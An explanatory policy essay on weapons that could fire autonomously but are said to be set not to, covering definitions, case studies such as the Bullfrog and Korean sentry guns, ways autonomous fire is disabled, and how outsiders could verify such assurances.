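# Weapons that could fire on their own but are set not to, and whether that assurance can be trusted

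## What does it mean for a weapon to be able to fire on its own but be set not to?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has turned it on, can pick and attack a target without a person approving that attack. Navies have used such weapons since about 1980, mainly to shoot down missiles that come in too fast for a human gunner. Since 2013 states have discussed, under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, whether to restrict them.

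A similar but less familiar group of weapons can find, follow and aim at a target without help. These weapons either have an autonomous fire function (the part of a weapon that lets it choose a target and fire without a person approving that shot) or could have one after a small change. Their makers or owners say that the function is off and that a person approves every shot. A function in this state is a disabled capability, meaning that it is present, or nearly present, but set not to operate.

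A rival state, a treaty negotiator or a villager living near the weapon might want to know whether to believe that it is set not to fire on its own. To judge that, they first need to know exactly what is switched off, which is a very small part of the machine.

### From detection to firing

A hypothetical gun turret stands at the edge of an airfield to shoot down small drones. A camera films the sky. Tracking software finds moving objects in the footage and follows them from frame to frame. A fire-control computer uses that track to calculate an aim point, drives the motors that swing the gun, and sends the signal to fire. A firing circuit carries the current that releases the trigger. An operator in a hut some distance away sits at a console with a screen and a button.

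A drone crosses the fence, and the turret goes through six steps.

1. **Detect.** The software registers a patch of pixels moving against the background.
2. **Identify.** It compares the shape and movement of the patch with stored profiles and scores it as a drone, not a bird.
3. **Track.** It gives the drone a number and predicts its path, and the fire-control computer keeps the gun pointed where drone and bullet will meet.
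4. **Select.** If several drones are in view, the software ranks them and puts one forward as the next to shoot.
5. **Approve.** The operator looks at the screen and presses the button for that drone.
6. **Fire.** The fire-control computer closes the firing circuit.

Now send the operator home. The first four steps go on exactly as before, and so does the sixth. For the turret to fire alone, the computer only has to treat its own "in range, gun aligned" signal as enough. A condition in the program that read "ready and approved" now reads "ready". Nobody has to add a sensor or improve the aim. (Whether the turret would then shoot at the right things is a separate matter, since the operator may have been the one catching the birds.)

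Real weapons policy allows the same arrangement. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines a category of semi-autonomous weapons, for which the operator chooses the target. Such a weapon can still do nearly everything that an autonomous one does. It may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize selected targets, and time the shot.

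This arrangement is not rare. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) counted 154 military systems with some autonomous targeting ability. In 50 of them, the software could do some or all of the detecting, tracking, prioritising and selecting, while a person kept the decision to attack. Another 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement. For 31 more, a fifth of the list and mostly air defence systems, they could not establish from open sources whether a person made the decision to attack. The count is nine years old, so it is a poor guide to today's arsenals.

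### Approval, supervision and full autonomy

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meaningful Human Command* that there is no agreed test for calling a weapon fully autonomous, and that the most commonly cited definition is the American one. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. The 2012 version of the directive said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy organisation that has criticised the policy, observed that the new text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

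Three arrangements matter for the turret. A mode is a setting that determines which steps the weapon carries out itself and which wait for a person, and changing it could switch the turret between these arrangements.

| Mode | The turret fires when | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Operator approval | the gun is ready and a person has approved this target | it stays silent |
| Supervised autonomy | the gun is ready and the person watching has not stopped it | it fires |
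| Full autonomy | the gun is ready | it fires, and nobody need be watching |

A weapon that requires operator approval fires only when a person gives a command for one target or engagement. Under supervised autonomy, the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Both arrangements put a person at the console, so they would look identical in a photograph. But if the operator faints or the cable to the console breaks, the weapon that requires approval stops firing, while the supervised one keeps firing unless its designers have also set it to hold fire when the link drops.

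The three categories are also popularly called human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, names that Boulanin and Verbruggen take from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report. They are easy to confuse in a press release. A spokesman who says that "a human is always overseeing the system" may be describing supervised autonomy, and the US Department of Defense explicitly counts supervised weapons as autonomous.

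The directive mentions weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and some loitering munitions (small aircraft that circle an area and then dive on a target) have both. Whether such a weapon counts as autonomous depends on which mode it is in, and on whether "autonomous" refers to what the weapon can do or what it is doing at the time.

An approval can also be so broad that the operator chooses none of the targets. If the operator presses the button once for "those four drones over the hangar", that still looks like approval. But if the operator presses it once at dusk for "any drone that crosses the fence tonight", no person has chosen any of the drones that the turret then shoots at. The directive draws roughly the same line. An operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but a model of tank does not count as a group.

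Hepworth and colleagues also report that the literature generally treats autonomy as a spectrum rather than a yes-or-no property. That seems right for a weapon as a whole, which may steer itself and recognise targets but still leave firing to a person. It is less true of the fifth step, because at a given moment the firing circuit either requires a person's command for this target or does not. An assurance about that step therefore has at least a chance of being precise.

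### Selecting is several steps too

The word "select" has two meanings here. The turret's software "selects" a drone by putting it at the top of a list, and the operator then approves it. Under the American definition, a weapon is semi-autonomous because the operator selects the target. So a maker could say "the system selects the target and a human decides", while a Pentagon lawyer would say that the human selects, even though they agree about how the turret works.

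In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), a professor of international law at Exeter, examines NATO's targeting doctrine and finds no single moment when a target is chosen. In a planned operation, staff nominate possible targets, gather information on them, check that they are lawful, rank them and approve some. The people who carry out the attack must still confirm that what they have found is the target on the list. When targets turn up unexpectedly, forces compress these steps into a faster cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

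Diplomats have also struggled with the vocabulary. In 2014 the International Committee of the Red Cross listed the functions that matter as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking. A year later it counted searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as part of "select". The UN expert group's draft of June 2026 refers to a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage" a target, and Sari counts at least five meanings of "identify" in the group's debates. These range from noticing that something is there, to matching it to a stored profile, to judging that it is lawful to attack.

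He concludes that even an autonomous weapon does not do all of its own selecting. Months before the drone arrived, someone decided what the software would classify as a drone, and a commander marked out the area of sky the gun covers. On this view, the important question is how the work is divided between people and machine.

The same reasoning applies to a weapon whose autonomous fire is off. The operator approves one item from a list that the software has already narrowed, and has usually not seen what it removed. Some UN delegations worry that a weapon could fall outside the definition altogether if a person merely rubber-stamps what the machine proposes. An assurance that "a human selects every target" is therefore too loose to check. "The gun cannot fire until a person presses the button for this target" is much better because someone could in principle find out whether it is true, though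 it does not cover how well the person chose.

### What "disabled" could mean

Suppose the turret's owner announces that autonomous fire is disabled. Several quite different turrets would fit the announcement.

- The console has a switch marked AUTO, and standing orders forbid the crew to touch it.
- The switch is gone from the crew's screen, but the setting is still in the software, behind a password that a technician has.
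- The installed software contains no instruction to fire without approval, though the maker has another version that does.
- The operator's button closes a second contact in the firing circuit, so the fire-control computer cannot complete the circuit alone. This is an interlock, a physical or electrical barrier that blocks firing until a set condition is met.
- Autonomous fire works against drones and is off only against people.

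The last case concerns scope, which someone who has heard only the short version of the announcement could easily miss. The others differ mainly in reversal time, the time it takes to make the disabled function work again. This is about a second for the AUTO switch, but for the second contact it depends on whether someone has a screwdriver and a wiring diagram at hand.

It is also hard to distinguish a disabled function from one that was never built. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, argue that autonomy is a set of capabilities that engineers can add to virtually any weapon, rather than a class of weapon, and that it is difficult to define when added components turn a "human controlled" system into an "autonomous" one. If they are right, a great many guns with a tracking camera and an electric trigger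 would need only modest programming to fire on their own, whatever their makers intended. Calling all of them weapons with a disabled function would make the term too broad to be useful. It makes sense to use the term when the earlier steps already work and the missing piece is small, though people will always be able to disagree about what counts as small.

### Three claims and a fourth question

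"Autonomous fire is disabled" sounds like one statement. It usually carries three.

The first claim is that the function is off now. It may cover one particular machine or every machine of that type, which is a good deal more to promise.

The second claim is that it will stay off. That depends on the turret's wiring, but also on what people do, including the technician with the password, the general who is losing a battle, and the company that sends out next year's update.

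The third claim is that outside observers can tell whether the first two are true. An outside observer is anyone without the owner's access, such as a rival state, an inspector, a journalist or the public. These observers have only the owner's word until there is verification, which is evidence about whether the assurance is true, gathered independently of what the owner says.

Two terms from the US Department of Defense's glossary help separate the first two claims. An "operating state" is a variable, or a set of them, that reflects the system's status. A "state transition matrix" describes the system's ability to move from one state to another. If the turret has four states (safe, approval, supervised and auto), the first claim is that it is not now in supervised or auto. The second is, at a minimum, that no row of the matrix leads from safe or approval into either of them. Even that is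 not quite enough, because a software update can replace the matrix. The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions. Soldiers would want this for most functions, but making a function easy to turn off often makes it easy to turn on as well.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose an inspector opens the turret on Tuesday, traces the wires and finds the second contact where the owner said it would be, but a mechanic bridges it on Wednesday. The function was off on Tuesday and an outsider could confirm it, but it did not stay off. Or suppose the contact is there and nobody ever touches it, but the airfield is closed to visitors. Then the owner is telling the truth about the present and the future, but a neighbouring state has no more reason to believe it than if the owner were lying.

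Whether turning off autonomous firing makes the weapon safe is a separate question from all three claims. Conn and colleagues say that whether a system is autonomous does not settle whether it is problematic. They note that software which only advises people, and so may not count as an autonomous weapon, could still lead to a significant increase in civilian deaths. Suppose the turret has a perfect interlock, inspected daily, and an operator who has two seconds per drone and presses the button every time. All three claims would hold, but a light aircraft carrying a family might still be in danger. It would also be a mistake to assume that a weapon is unsafe because nobody can verify the assurance. The assurance may be true, and the weapon may be safer as a result.

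### Who gives the assurance, and to whom

It also matters who says that a turret is set not to fire on its own. The maker, which speaks to customers, export licensing officials, investors and the press, knows the design better than anyone and can say with authority how the turret left the factory. But it may not know which mode the turret is in after the sale.

An armed force is in nearly the opposite position, because it controls the mode and trains the crews but may never have seen the source code. Much of what it says on the subject consists of orders to its own people. Directive 3000.09, for example, binds the department's own commanders and offices, who have access to the weapons that no outsider has. When an armed force repeats the same words to a parliament, an ally or the public, it is asking people who cannot inspect the weapons to trust it.

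A state gives its assurance to other states, in a negotiation or a formal declaration, and the assurance covers all its forces for years to come. It is therefore the broadest assurance and the hardest to support with facts about a particular gun. A maker can truthfully say "we ship it with autonomous fire off" even if the army has turned it on, and an army can truthfully say "our crews approve every shot" while the government refuses to promise anything about next year.

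## Which weapons have been described this way, and could anyone check?

Allen Control Systems, a company in Austin, Texas, sells the Bullfrog, a motorised mount with cameras and software for machine guns that armies already own. It works much like the turret on the airfield. The version for the M240, a standard American machine gun, weighs about 300 pounds and can fire 850 rounds a minute at drones up to 800 metres away. Since 2024 the company and the press have described the Bullfrog as a weapon that could fire on its own, as one that fires on its own under supervision, and as one whose software prevents it from firing on its own.

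There have been similar disputes over older robot sentries from South Korea and Israel. Everyone agrees that these guns can find and follow a target, but it is still unclear whether they can also fire on their own and whether their owners let them.

### The Bullfrog

In 2024 the US Department of Defense tested the Bullfrog at an event for prototype weapons. The company's chief strategy officer, Brice Cooper, told WIRED that the gun was "fully autonomous-capable" and that the company was waiting for the government to decide what it needed. Tangermann relayed the remark in *US Military Tests AI-Powered Machine Gun* and added that strict policies on lethal autonomous weapons still required a person to approve firing. On this account, the gun could already fire on its own and only policy prevented it. By "capable," Cooper may also have meant that the company could add the function quickly if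 a customer asked.

Later descriptions differed. Mathews (2025), who toured the company's showroom for the magazine *Fortune*, called the Bullfrog an autonomous gun turret but explained that it aims so that a human can shoot. According to the company's account in *Defense and Munitions*, the gun hit all seven drones within range at an army exercise called Project Convergence, and more than 40 soldiers qualified to operate it in under 30 minutes. Training that short could be enough whether operators mostly look at a screen and press a button or just watch the gun fire.

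The company then sold the gun to the armed forces of South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Sengupta's report for the defence publisher Janes, *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, described the system as "fully autonomous" with a human "on the loop". Taken literally, this means supervised autonomy, in which the South Korean and Emirati guns would need no operator approval to fire. But Sengupta credits the company for the technical figures and gives no source for this description, and writers often confuse "on the loop" with "in the loop". The description is therefore weak evidence that the exported guns work differently from the American ones.

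In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog for L-MADIS, an anti-drone system carried on two small all-terrain vehicles. The first contract, for a prototype, was worth $6.2 million, according to TechSpot. In its press release, Allen Control Systems called the gun an "autonomous weapon system" and did not mention an operator's approval. Breaking Defense's *Marine Corps selects new robotic weapon system for L-MADIS integration* (2026) also called it an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon directive uses that term for a weapon that needs no operator approval, though the company may not have had the directive in mind.

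The company had also published footage that, as TechSpot noted, shows the gun switching from targets in the air to targets on the ground. The company then contacted The Register, a technology news site, to clarify that the gun could identify and target people but could not attack them without human oversight. A representative said that it had "robust software protections against the fully autonomous engagement of designated targets, including human combatants".

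This assurance is narrower than it sounds. The protections are in software rather than a gap in the firing circuit, so they presumably block something that would otherwise work. "Fully autonomous" also doesn't cover supervised autonomy, so the company could have given the same assurance about a gun that fires without waiting for the marine who watches it.

Press descriptions of the crew's work are more specific. TechSpot reports that the software presents targets to an operator for approval. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media writes that the operator issues only the command to fire. According to StrategyPage's *Machinegun Drone Destruction System* (2026), the Marine operator makes the firing decision. These accounts describe operator approval, which is the most likely way the Marines will use the gun. However, all three may be based on information from the company, so their agreement is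 weaker evidence than it seems.

Cooper's remark and the later statement can both be true, because a function can exist but be blocked. They were meant for different audiences. Tangermann described the company in 2024 as keen to reassure the military that the gun could operate with full autonomy, and two years later the company was reassuring the public that the gun would not operate that way.

An outsider could check a little of this. Anyone can watch the company's videos and see the gun turn from the sky to the ground. *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (Sampson, 2026) describes footage in which the barrel adjusts, fires and adjusts again, with no service member's finger near the trigger. The video would look the same whether or not someone out of frame had approved each burst. The software is proprietary, and the armed forces withhold even simpler facts.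 In *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles*, the chief executive told Roaten about a $1.5 million contract to fit the gun to some of the army's most widely deployed vehicles, but said the company was not allowed to name them.

A reporter could also have asked whether the protections come with every Bullfrog, including those for South Korea and the Emirates, and whether a customer can remove them. The statement left both questions open, and they are practical ones, since Sampson reports that the US Army and Navy already use the gun. Taylor (2026), in *Counter-drone weapon station to be integrated on uncrewed surface vessels*, describes a plan to mount it on uncrewed boats. The operator's approval would then have to travel over a data link, so what the gun does when the link fails would matter a good deal.

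Агеев, writing for a Russian defence site, accepted that the operator decides when the Bullfrog M240 opens fire, but doubted that its ability to fire on its own would stay switched off. His article, *Роботизированная боевая система Bullfrog M240 может самостоятельно отслеживать и выцеливать людей* (the title means that the gun can track and aim at people by itself), put the gun one step away from a "licence to kill" and reported fears that crossing that line is only a matter of time.

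### Samsung's sentry and the denials

Samsung Techwin built the SGR-A1 in the 2000s to watch the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the strip about four kilometres wide that separates North and South Korea. Its cameras and heat and motion detectors could pick out a person up to two miles away by day. It carried a light machine gun, and it could give a spoken warning and recognise a person who raised their hands in surrender.

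Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, found conflicting evidence on whether the South Korean sentry gun could fire by itself. In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, told an engineers' association that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot could make the decision. A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research stated that the gun had an autonomous function, as did the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several large news outlets.

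Samsung denied that the SGR-A1 could fire on its own. In 2007 the company told *Popular Science* that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said that the robots "cannot automatically fire". Army Technology, reporting a trial at a guard post, also described a gun that an operator can order to open fire. SIPRI agreed in its 2017 survey, but with the qualifier "reportedly". It said that the SGR-A1 could only alert an operator, who then took control, and that each gun needed at least two people, an operator and a commander.

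Velez-Green thinks the reports of an automatic mode are reliable, but he concludes only that outsiders cannot be sure. He is right to be cautious. An engineer might well say that a human "should" decide even if the gun had no automatic mode, so that word doesn't show that it has one. Velez-Green lists many institutions and news outlets but does not say how any of them found out, so they may all be repeating a single report.

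The denials are not much better as evidence. Velez-Green argues that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an automatic mode even if the gun had one. He cites Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, who said that the South Koreans had received a lot of bad press about killer robots on their border. Samsung and South Korea would therefore have issued the same denial whether or not it was true, so it should hardly change anyone's mind.

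Velez-Green argues that a sentry with supervised autonomy would deter North Korea better than one that waits for approval, because several attacks at once could overwhelm operators who have to approve every shot. If he is right, South Korea may have had a motive to let North Korea's generals believe in the automatic mode while everyone else believed the spokesman.

Of the things Samsung mentioned, the key was the easiest to check. A visitor at the console could have seen whether it was there and asked to watch someone try to fire without it. A failed attempt would have supported Samsung's account of the manual controls, but it would not have ruled out another way for the software to fire the weapon.

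Published accounts disagree about where the guns stood. SIPRI states that the 1953 armistice forbids weapons in the DMZ and that South Korea therefore never fielded them there, though its army tried the SGR-A1 abroad, notably in Afghanistan and Iraq. Velez-Green repeats reports that South Korea tested the robot in the DMZ in 2010 and that several were in operation. *AI And Drones On The Korean DMZ* (StrategyPage, 2026) says South Korea installed unmanned towers with machine guns "along" the DMZ sixteen years earlier. The disagreement may partly be about whether a gun beside the zone counts as being in it. Even so, a setting in a gun tower's software is much harder to see than the tower itself, which is a large object on one of the most closely watched borders in the world.

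### The Super aEgis II and Sentry Tech

DODAAM, another South Korean company, has been much more open about its sentry, the Super aEgis II, a heavy machine gun on a turret that it finished in 2010. According to SIPRI, which cites a 2015 BBC report, the company first designed the gun to carry out every step itself, including firing. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM revised it to offer three modes, which correspond to operator approval, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. In the approval mode, the operator types a password to enable firing and then gives a manual command to shoot. DODAAM said that all its customers had set the gun to this mode.

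The Super aEgis II is the clearest example of a disabled capability among these weapons. Its maker, DODAAM, says the gun has an autonomous firing function, so the assurance is only about the setting. This is why two accurate descriptions of the gun can sound contradictory. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* describes a robot that can detect and fire at people autonomously at up to three kilometres, while DODAAM says it waits for a password and a command.

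There is some reason to believe DODAAM's history of the gun, since a company gains little by inventing a story in which its first design alarmed potential customers, although the story does end with a safer product. Its statement about customers is harder to rely on. SIPRI reports exports to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where the guns protect air bases and some critical infrastructure. An outsider would have had to see the console at one of those bases more than once to confirm the setting. DODAAM itself may have known only what its customers told it, and the statement is now eleven years old.

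Outsiders have less evidence about Sentry Tech, a weapon from the Israeli company Rafael that Israeli forces have used to guard the border with Gaza. SIPRI, citing a June 2007 article in *Jane's Defence Weekly*, groups it with Samsung's gun as a weapon that reportedly can only alert an operator. The operator then takes control, uses the cameras and audio equipment to warn the person on the screen, and decides whether to fire. SIPRI's survey lists no automatic mode for Sentry Tech, so it neither supports nor rules out the idea that Israel planned one and held it back as a matter of policy.

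If SIPRI's description is right and complete, "disabled" may be the wrong word, because nobody had built the function. A farmer on the Gaza side of the fence could not tell whether the function was disabled or had never been built, or whether someone had added it after 2007.

### Guns with an acknowledged automatic mode

Navies are much more open about automatic fire. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends American warships against missiles that have got past their other defenses. Its computer works out whether an object is approaching, whether its current path would hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects within a set range of speeds, which the crew can adjust by hand.

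SIPRI describes two modes for air defence weapons in general, operator approval and supervised autonomy. Aegis, a combat system that links a warship's sensors and weapons, also has a fully automatic mode, which SIPRI says is reserved for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Crews of the land-based Patriot missile system choose the mode according to the threat. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences.

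Some weapons have no mode in which a person approves each shot. SIPRI examined 17 models of active protection system, which shoot down rockets and missiles just before they hit a tank. Once a crew activates one, it does everything by itself, because there is too little time for a person to approve or even supervise the shot. Crews can shut it down if something goes wrong.

Owners risk little by being open about these weapons. The bad press that Asaro described was about robots that might shoot people, and a navy is unlikely to attract much of it by saying that its ships shoot down missiles automatically. Saying so may even deter an attacker. Outsiders can therefore learn whether the function exists from reference books and conference papers, where SIPRI found much of its material.

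It is harder to find out when the function is on, even for these weapons. SIPRI only assumes that guns like the Phalanx normally run under supervised autonomy. The assumption is reasonable because these guns are the last line of defence. SIPRI found too little information about navies' and armies' rules of engagement to compare the systems.

SIPRI notes that the Phalanx and the robot sentries are technically similar, though the sentries use smaller ammunition and usually aim at people. In 2017 the sentries were the only type of weapon in its survey that used recognition software to detect human targets. Owners seem to treat people and projectiles differently as targets, even with the same gun. The Phalanx can fire at fast boats as well as missiles, but its land version, the Centurion, engages only projectiles in the air. SIPRI attributes this limit mainly to the greater risk of hitting the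 wrong thing on land.

The Bullfrog falls on both sides of this divide. It does the job of a small, cheap Phalanx when aimed at a drone, and of an SGR-A1 when aimed at a person. Its maker can advertise its autonomy against drones without much embarrassment. This dual role probably explains why the company could call it an autonomous weapon in a press release and stress its software protections to a reporter in the same month.

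### What is known about actual use

None of these published accounts includes a confirmed case of a Bullfrog or one of the three sentries firing at a person without an operator's command. SIPRI concluded that the sentries, as armies were using them in 2017, were closer to armed surveillance systems that hand control to a person once they detect someone. That is probably the best description of ordinary practice, but it depends heavily on what the makers said. The armed forces that set the modes are mostly just listed as customers.

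Reports of combat use can rest on very little evidence. SIPRI mentions an allegation that the South Korean army used the Athena, a version of the Super aEgis II on an unmanned vehicle, in combat in Iraq, but says very little public information exists. One of its two sources for this is an article from November 2005. SIPRI also says that DODAAM finished developing the Super aEgis II five years later, so the article may well be about a different robot.

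Outsiders sometimes learn who decided to fire because a disaster forces disclosure. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a warship with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner. Researchers later described what the system showed the crew and how the officers reached their decision, so it is on record that people chose to fire and that the system did not fire automatically. Nobody has published a comparable account of a sentry gun on a quiet stretch of fence.

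## How is autonomous fire switched off, and how easily can it be switched back on?

The Bullfrog's maker says that software protections keep its gun from firing on its own, and DODAAM says that its customers' guns wait for a password and a command. Neither statement makes clear how hard it would be to undo the protection. Depending on how the software blocks the shot, a gunner might be able to remove the block during a drone attack, or programmers might need weeks to do so.

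### Seven ways to stop the shot

Owners have at least seven ways to keep the turret at the airfield from firing on its own. The weakest is a written rule against it, and the strongest is leaving out a part it needs to do so. The order of the others is rough because much depends on who holds the password or the spare part.

Autonomous fire is switched off by a written order not to select AUTO. Nothing in the turret enforces the order, so the gun can fire on its own a second after a gunner disobeys it or a commander withdraws it.

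The program checks the operator's mode setting before it lets the gun fire, but anyone at the console can change that setting. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, uses the term "engineering permission state" for the actions that a weapon's software may take without new human input. In its example, a loitering munition loses its data link and satellite navigation, and the software narrows its own permissions. The link then returns intermittently. If the designers let the software widen its permissions again at that point, the mode changes without anyone touching a console.

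A password or licence check keeps the program out of AUTO until someone types the password or loads a licence file from the maker. If the crew's sergeant has the password, it gives little more protection than the setting alone. If the maker issues a separate licence for each gun from an office abroad, the army has to request each one, and the maker keeps a record of the request that the crew cannot erase.

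Engineers can also leave the feature out of the software build, meaning the particular version of the program that runs on the turret. No menu or password then leads to firing without approval, and someone has to load a different build. That takes a technician perhaps an hour if the other build exists. If it does not, programmers with the source code have to write it, which for such a small change might take days. The installed file will differ afterwards, but whoever loaded the autonomous build can put the old one back before an inspection. (Proving which build is running is a technical problem of its own.)

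The army can go further by removing the targeting model, the file that lets the software recognise a drone in the camera's picture. Without it, the turret has no target to aim at, so the computer never reaches the point of firing. The operator also loses the model's help and has to find the drone on the screen himself and follow it with a joystick. If the army kept a copy, it can restore the model by copying a file. Otherwise it has to train a new one, which could take weeks or months.

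The last two ways to switch off autonomous fire are physical. One is a hand-closed firing circuit, the interlock whose second contact only the operator's button can close. To undo this, someone has to go to the turret or the hut and alter the wiring, and an inspector could photograph the change.

However, this interlock needs a wire between the hut and the gun. If the operator works by radio, the button only sends a message, and a receiver at the gun closes the contact. Other software could in principle send the same message. A "hand-closed" firing circuit on an uncrewed boat is therefore another software protection.

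Finally, a mechanic can take out the motor or electromagnet that pulls the trigger (the firing actuator). The turret still aims, but a person has to stand behind the gun to fire it. Few owners would accept this, since they paid for a gun they could fire from the hut.

The times below are estimates for an invented turret, based on what each change involves. Real weapons could differ a great deal.

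| What disables the function | Who can undo it | Reversal time and skill (estimates) | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order or doctrine | A commander, or a disobedient crew | Seconds; no skill | A new order, if anyone wrote one; perhaps a log entry |
| Operator setting | Anyone at the console | Seconds; basic training | A log entry, if the turret keeps a log |
| Password or licence | Whoever holds the password or issues the licence | Seconds with it; days to months without it, for a skilled engineer | A log entry; the maker's licence records |
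| Build without the feature | The maker, or anyone able to load software | About an hour if another build exists; days to weeks if not, for programmers | A different file and version number, until someone restores the old build |
| No targeting model | Anyone with a copy of the file, or a team able to train a new one | Minutes to an hour with a copy; weeks to months without | The file is present again |
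| Hand-closed firing circuit | An electrician with access to the wiring | An hour to a day | Altered wiring, broken seals |
| No firing actuator | A mechanic with the part | Hours with a spare; days to weeks without | A visible part on the gun |

Spare parts and backup copies can change much of the ranking of how hard each method is to reverse. A turret is much harder to restore if the only copy of its model has been deleted than if its actuator has been removed but kept in a drawer in the same hut. An outsider who hears that the owner "removed" something should therefore ask what happened to any copies or spares.

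Official procedure can also take longer than the physical work. The Pentagon's directive requires senior review when a service modifies a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, unless one of several exemptions applies. Three senior officials must approve before formal development and three again before fielding, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) by Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive. The review might add months for an army that follows the rules, but it would not delay a crew that made the change without approval.

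### What deleting the last step leaves behind

Four of the seven ways to switch off autonomous fire change only the permission to fire, so the turret can still detect, track and aim. Owners want this because an operator has only seconds to approve a shot, and by then the software needs to have found the drone, followed it and pointed the gun. A weapon that requires operator approval therefore needs nearly all the software of one that fires on its own. The hand-closed circuit also leaves this software in place and only makes autonomous fire harder to restore.

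The DroneHunter, made by Fortem Technologies in Utah, shows how little code can separate two very different uses. It is a drone that catches other drones in a net. Radar tracks the target, software steers the drone, and a person only has to authorise the hunt. The company's co-founder Adam Robertson says all its customers want a human in the loop. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* described the machine as "one small step removed" from the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon, though it does not target people.

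Robertson originally had delivery drones in mind, which need to detect other aircraft to avoid them. Making the drones attack those aircraft instead was, in Undark's words, "almost as simple as switching a plus sign to a minus sign".

The change of purpose was small, but making a product that worked reliably took years. Fortem received a $1.5 million development grant from the US Air Force and has since run thousands of tests, partly so that the software can tell a drone from a bird.

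The turret has two reversal times for the same reason. It could be firing on its own within seconds of someone changing the mode. It might take much longer before a sensible commander would leave it unattended overnight, because every evening the operator may have been rejecting a bird or a light aircraft that the software had wrongly picked as a target. Someone would first have to measure how often the software is wrong, and probably improve it.

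Ordinary use with operator approval could shorten that second period. The turret can record each picture the operator sees and whether the operator approves or rejects the target. After a summer, the army could count how often the operator overruled the software, and engineers could use the rejected pictures to train a better model. The army would then know a good deal about how the turret would perform without an operator, even though it had never let the turret fire that way. An owner can also collect these records for a good reason, such as checking whether operators are paying attention.

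Some of the shared software comes from outside the arms industry. Conn and colleagues list the misuse of civilian face recognition, such as the kind that unlocks phones, among the risks of a system that targets people by their faces. They want developers to keep a record of every autonomous capability in a weapon, along with its code, sensors and known risks. An inspector would learn much more from this record than from the word "disabled", but they expect most of these records to stay secret.

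Autonomy software and the machine it controls can also be separate products. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* reports that in February 2026 Sidekick, a program from Collins Aerospace, completed a four-hour semi-autonomous test flight on an uncrewed General Atomics aircraft. An operator on the ground gave high-level commands and kept full supervisory control. The program and the aircraft's systems exchanged data through an open interface. Such interfaces let an air force change software suppliers without buying new aircraft. They could also make it easier to replace a program that waits for approval to fire with one that does not, although the flight did not test this.

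### One update, many turrets

If an army has 200 turrets on a network, it could undo the first five protections remotely by sending a new order, setting, licence, build or model. The physical protections are much stronger across a fleet, because someone has to visit each turret to rewire its firing circuit or fit an actuator. This may take only an hour on one turret, but might take a small team several weeks for all 200. These times are also estimates.

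DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, has used updates both to impose a limit and to remove it. Its geofencing system, introduced in 2013, compares a drone's GPS position with a map of no-fly zones. Fortune (2015) reported that the drone would warn its user near a restricted area and refuse to enter it. Owners in the United States and Europe were to receive the system in a "mandatory" update from December 2015.

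On 13 January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States. They became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where pilots get an alert but no automatic restriction, according to DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025). DJI (2025) said the flight app would replace the company's own map data with data from the US aviation regulator. Owners had to connect the app to the internet and click "Update", but did not have to change anything on the drone itself.

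DJI had already made the change in Britain, Belgium, Germany, France and other European countries during 2024. It had good reasons, since regulators had drawn up their own maps, drones now broadcast an identity that authorities can read, and the law puts final responsibility on the person flying. But DJI also described the original system as voluntary, so the company was free to remove the limit, and airport neighbours who had relied on it had no say.

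The comparison with weapons is imperfect. Drones whose owners never clicked "Update" presumably kept their old zones for a while, so the fleet would not have changed all at once. Many weapons are kept off the internet, so a technician has to bring the update on a laptop, which is slower. An army may also refuse a maker's update. Outsiders know about DJI's change because DJI announced it, but an army that sent the same kind of update to its turrets would have no reason to publish the date.

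Physical access also helps people stop a weapon that should not be firing. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, noted that crews of defensive weapons with supervised autonomy could physically disable a gun that did not respond to software commands. Such weapons then stood close to the people they protected. Scharre points out that the Pentagon's 2023 directive no longer requires them to. A turret with nobody near it is harder to tamper with by hand, but its owner depends entirely on software to turn it off.

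### Taking an ability out of a trained model

An owner might prefer to remove only one ability from the targeting model, such as recognising people, rather than delete the whole model. The turret could still pick out drones but not farmers.

This is difficult because a trained model is a file of millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, that a computer has adjusted by working through examples. The ability to recognise people isn't stored on any one line of the file, so engineers cannot just delete it. They can train the model on everything and then adjust it until the ability no longer shows, which researchers call unlearning or suppression. Or they can filter the training data, leaving out the relevant examples so that the model never learns the ability. Much of the research on which method lasts longer concerns language models, the kind behind chatbots, because anyone can download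 some of them and train them further.

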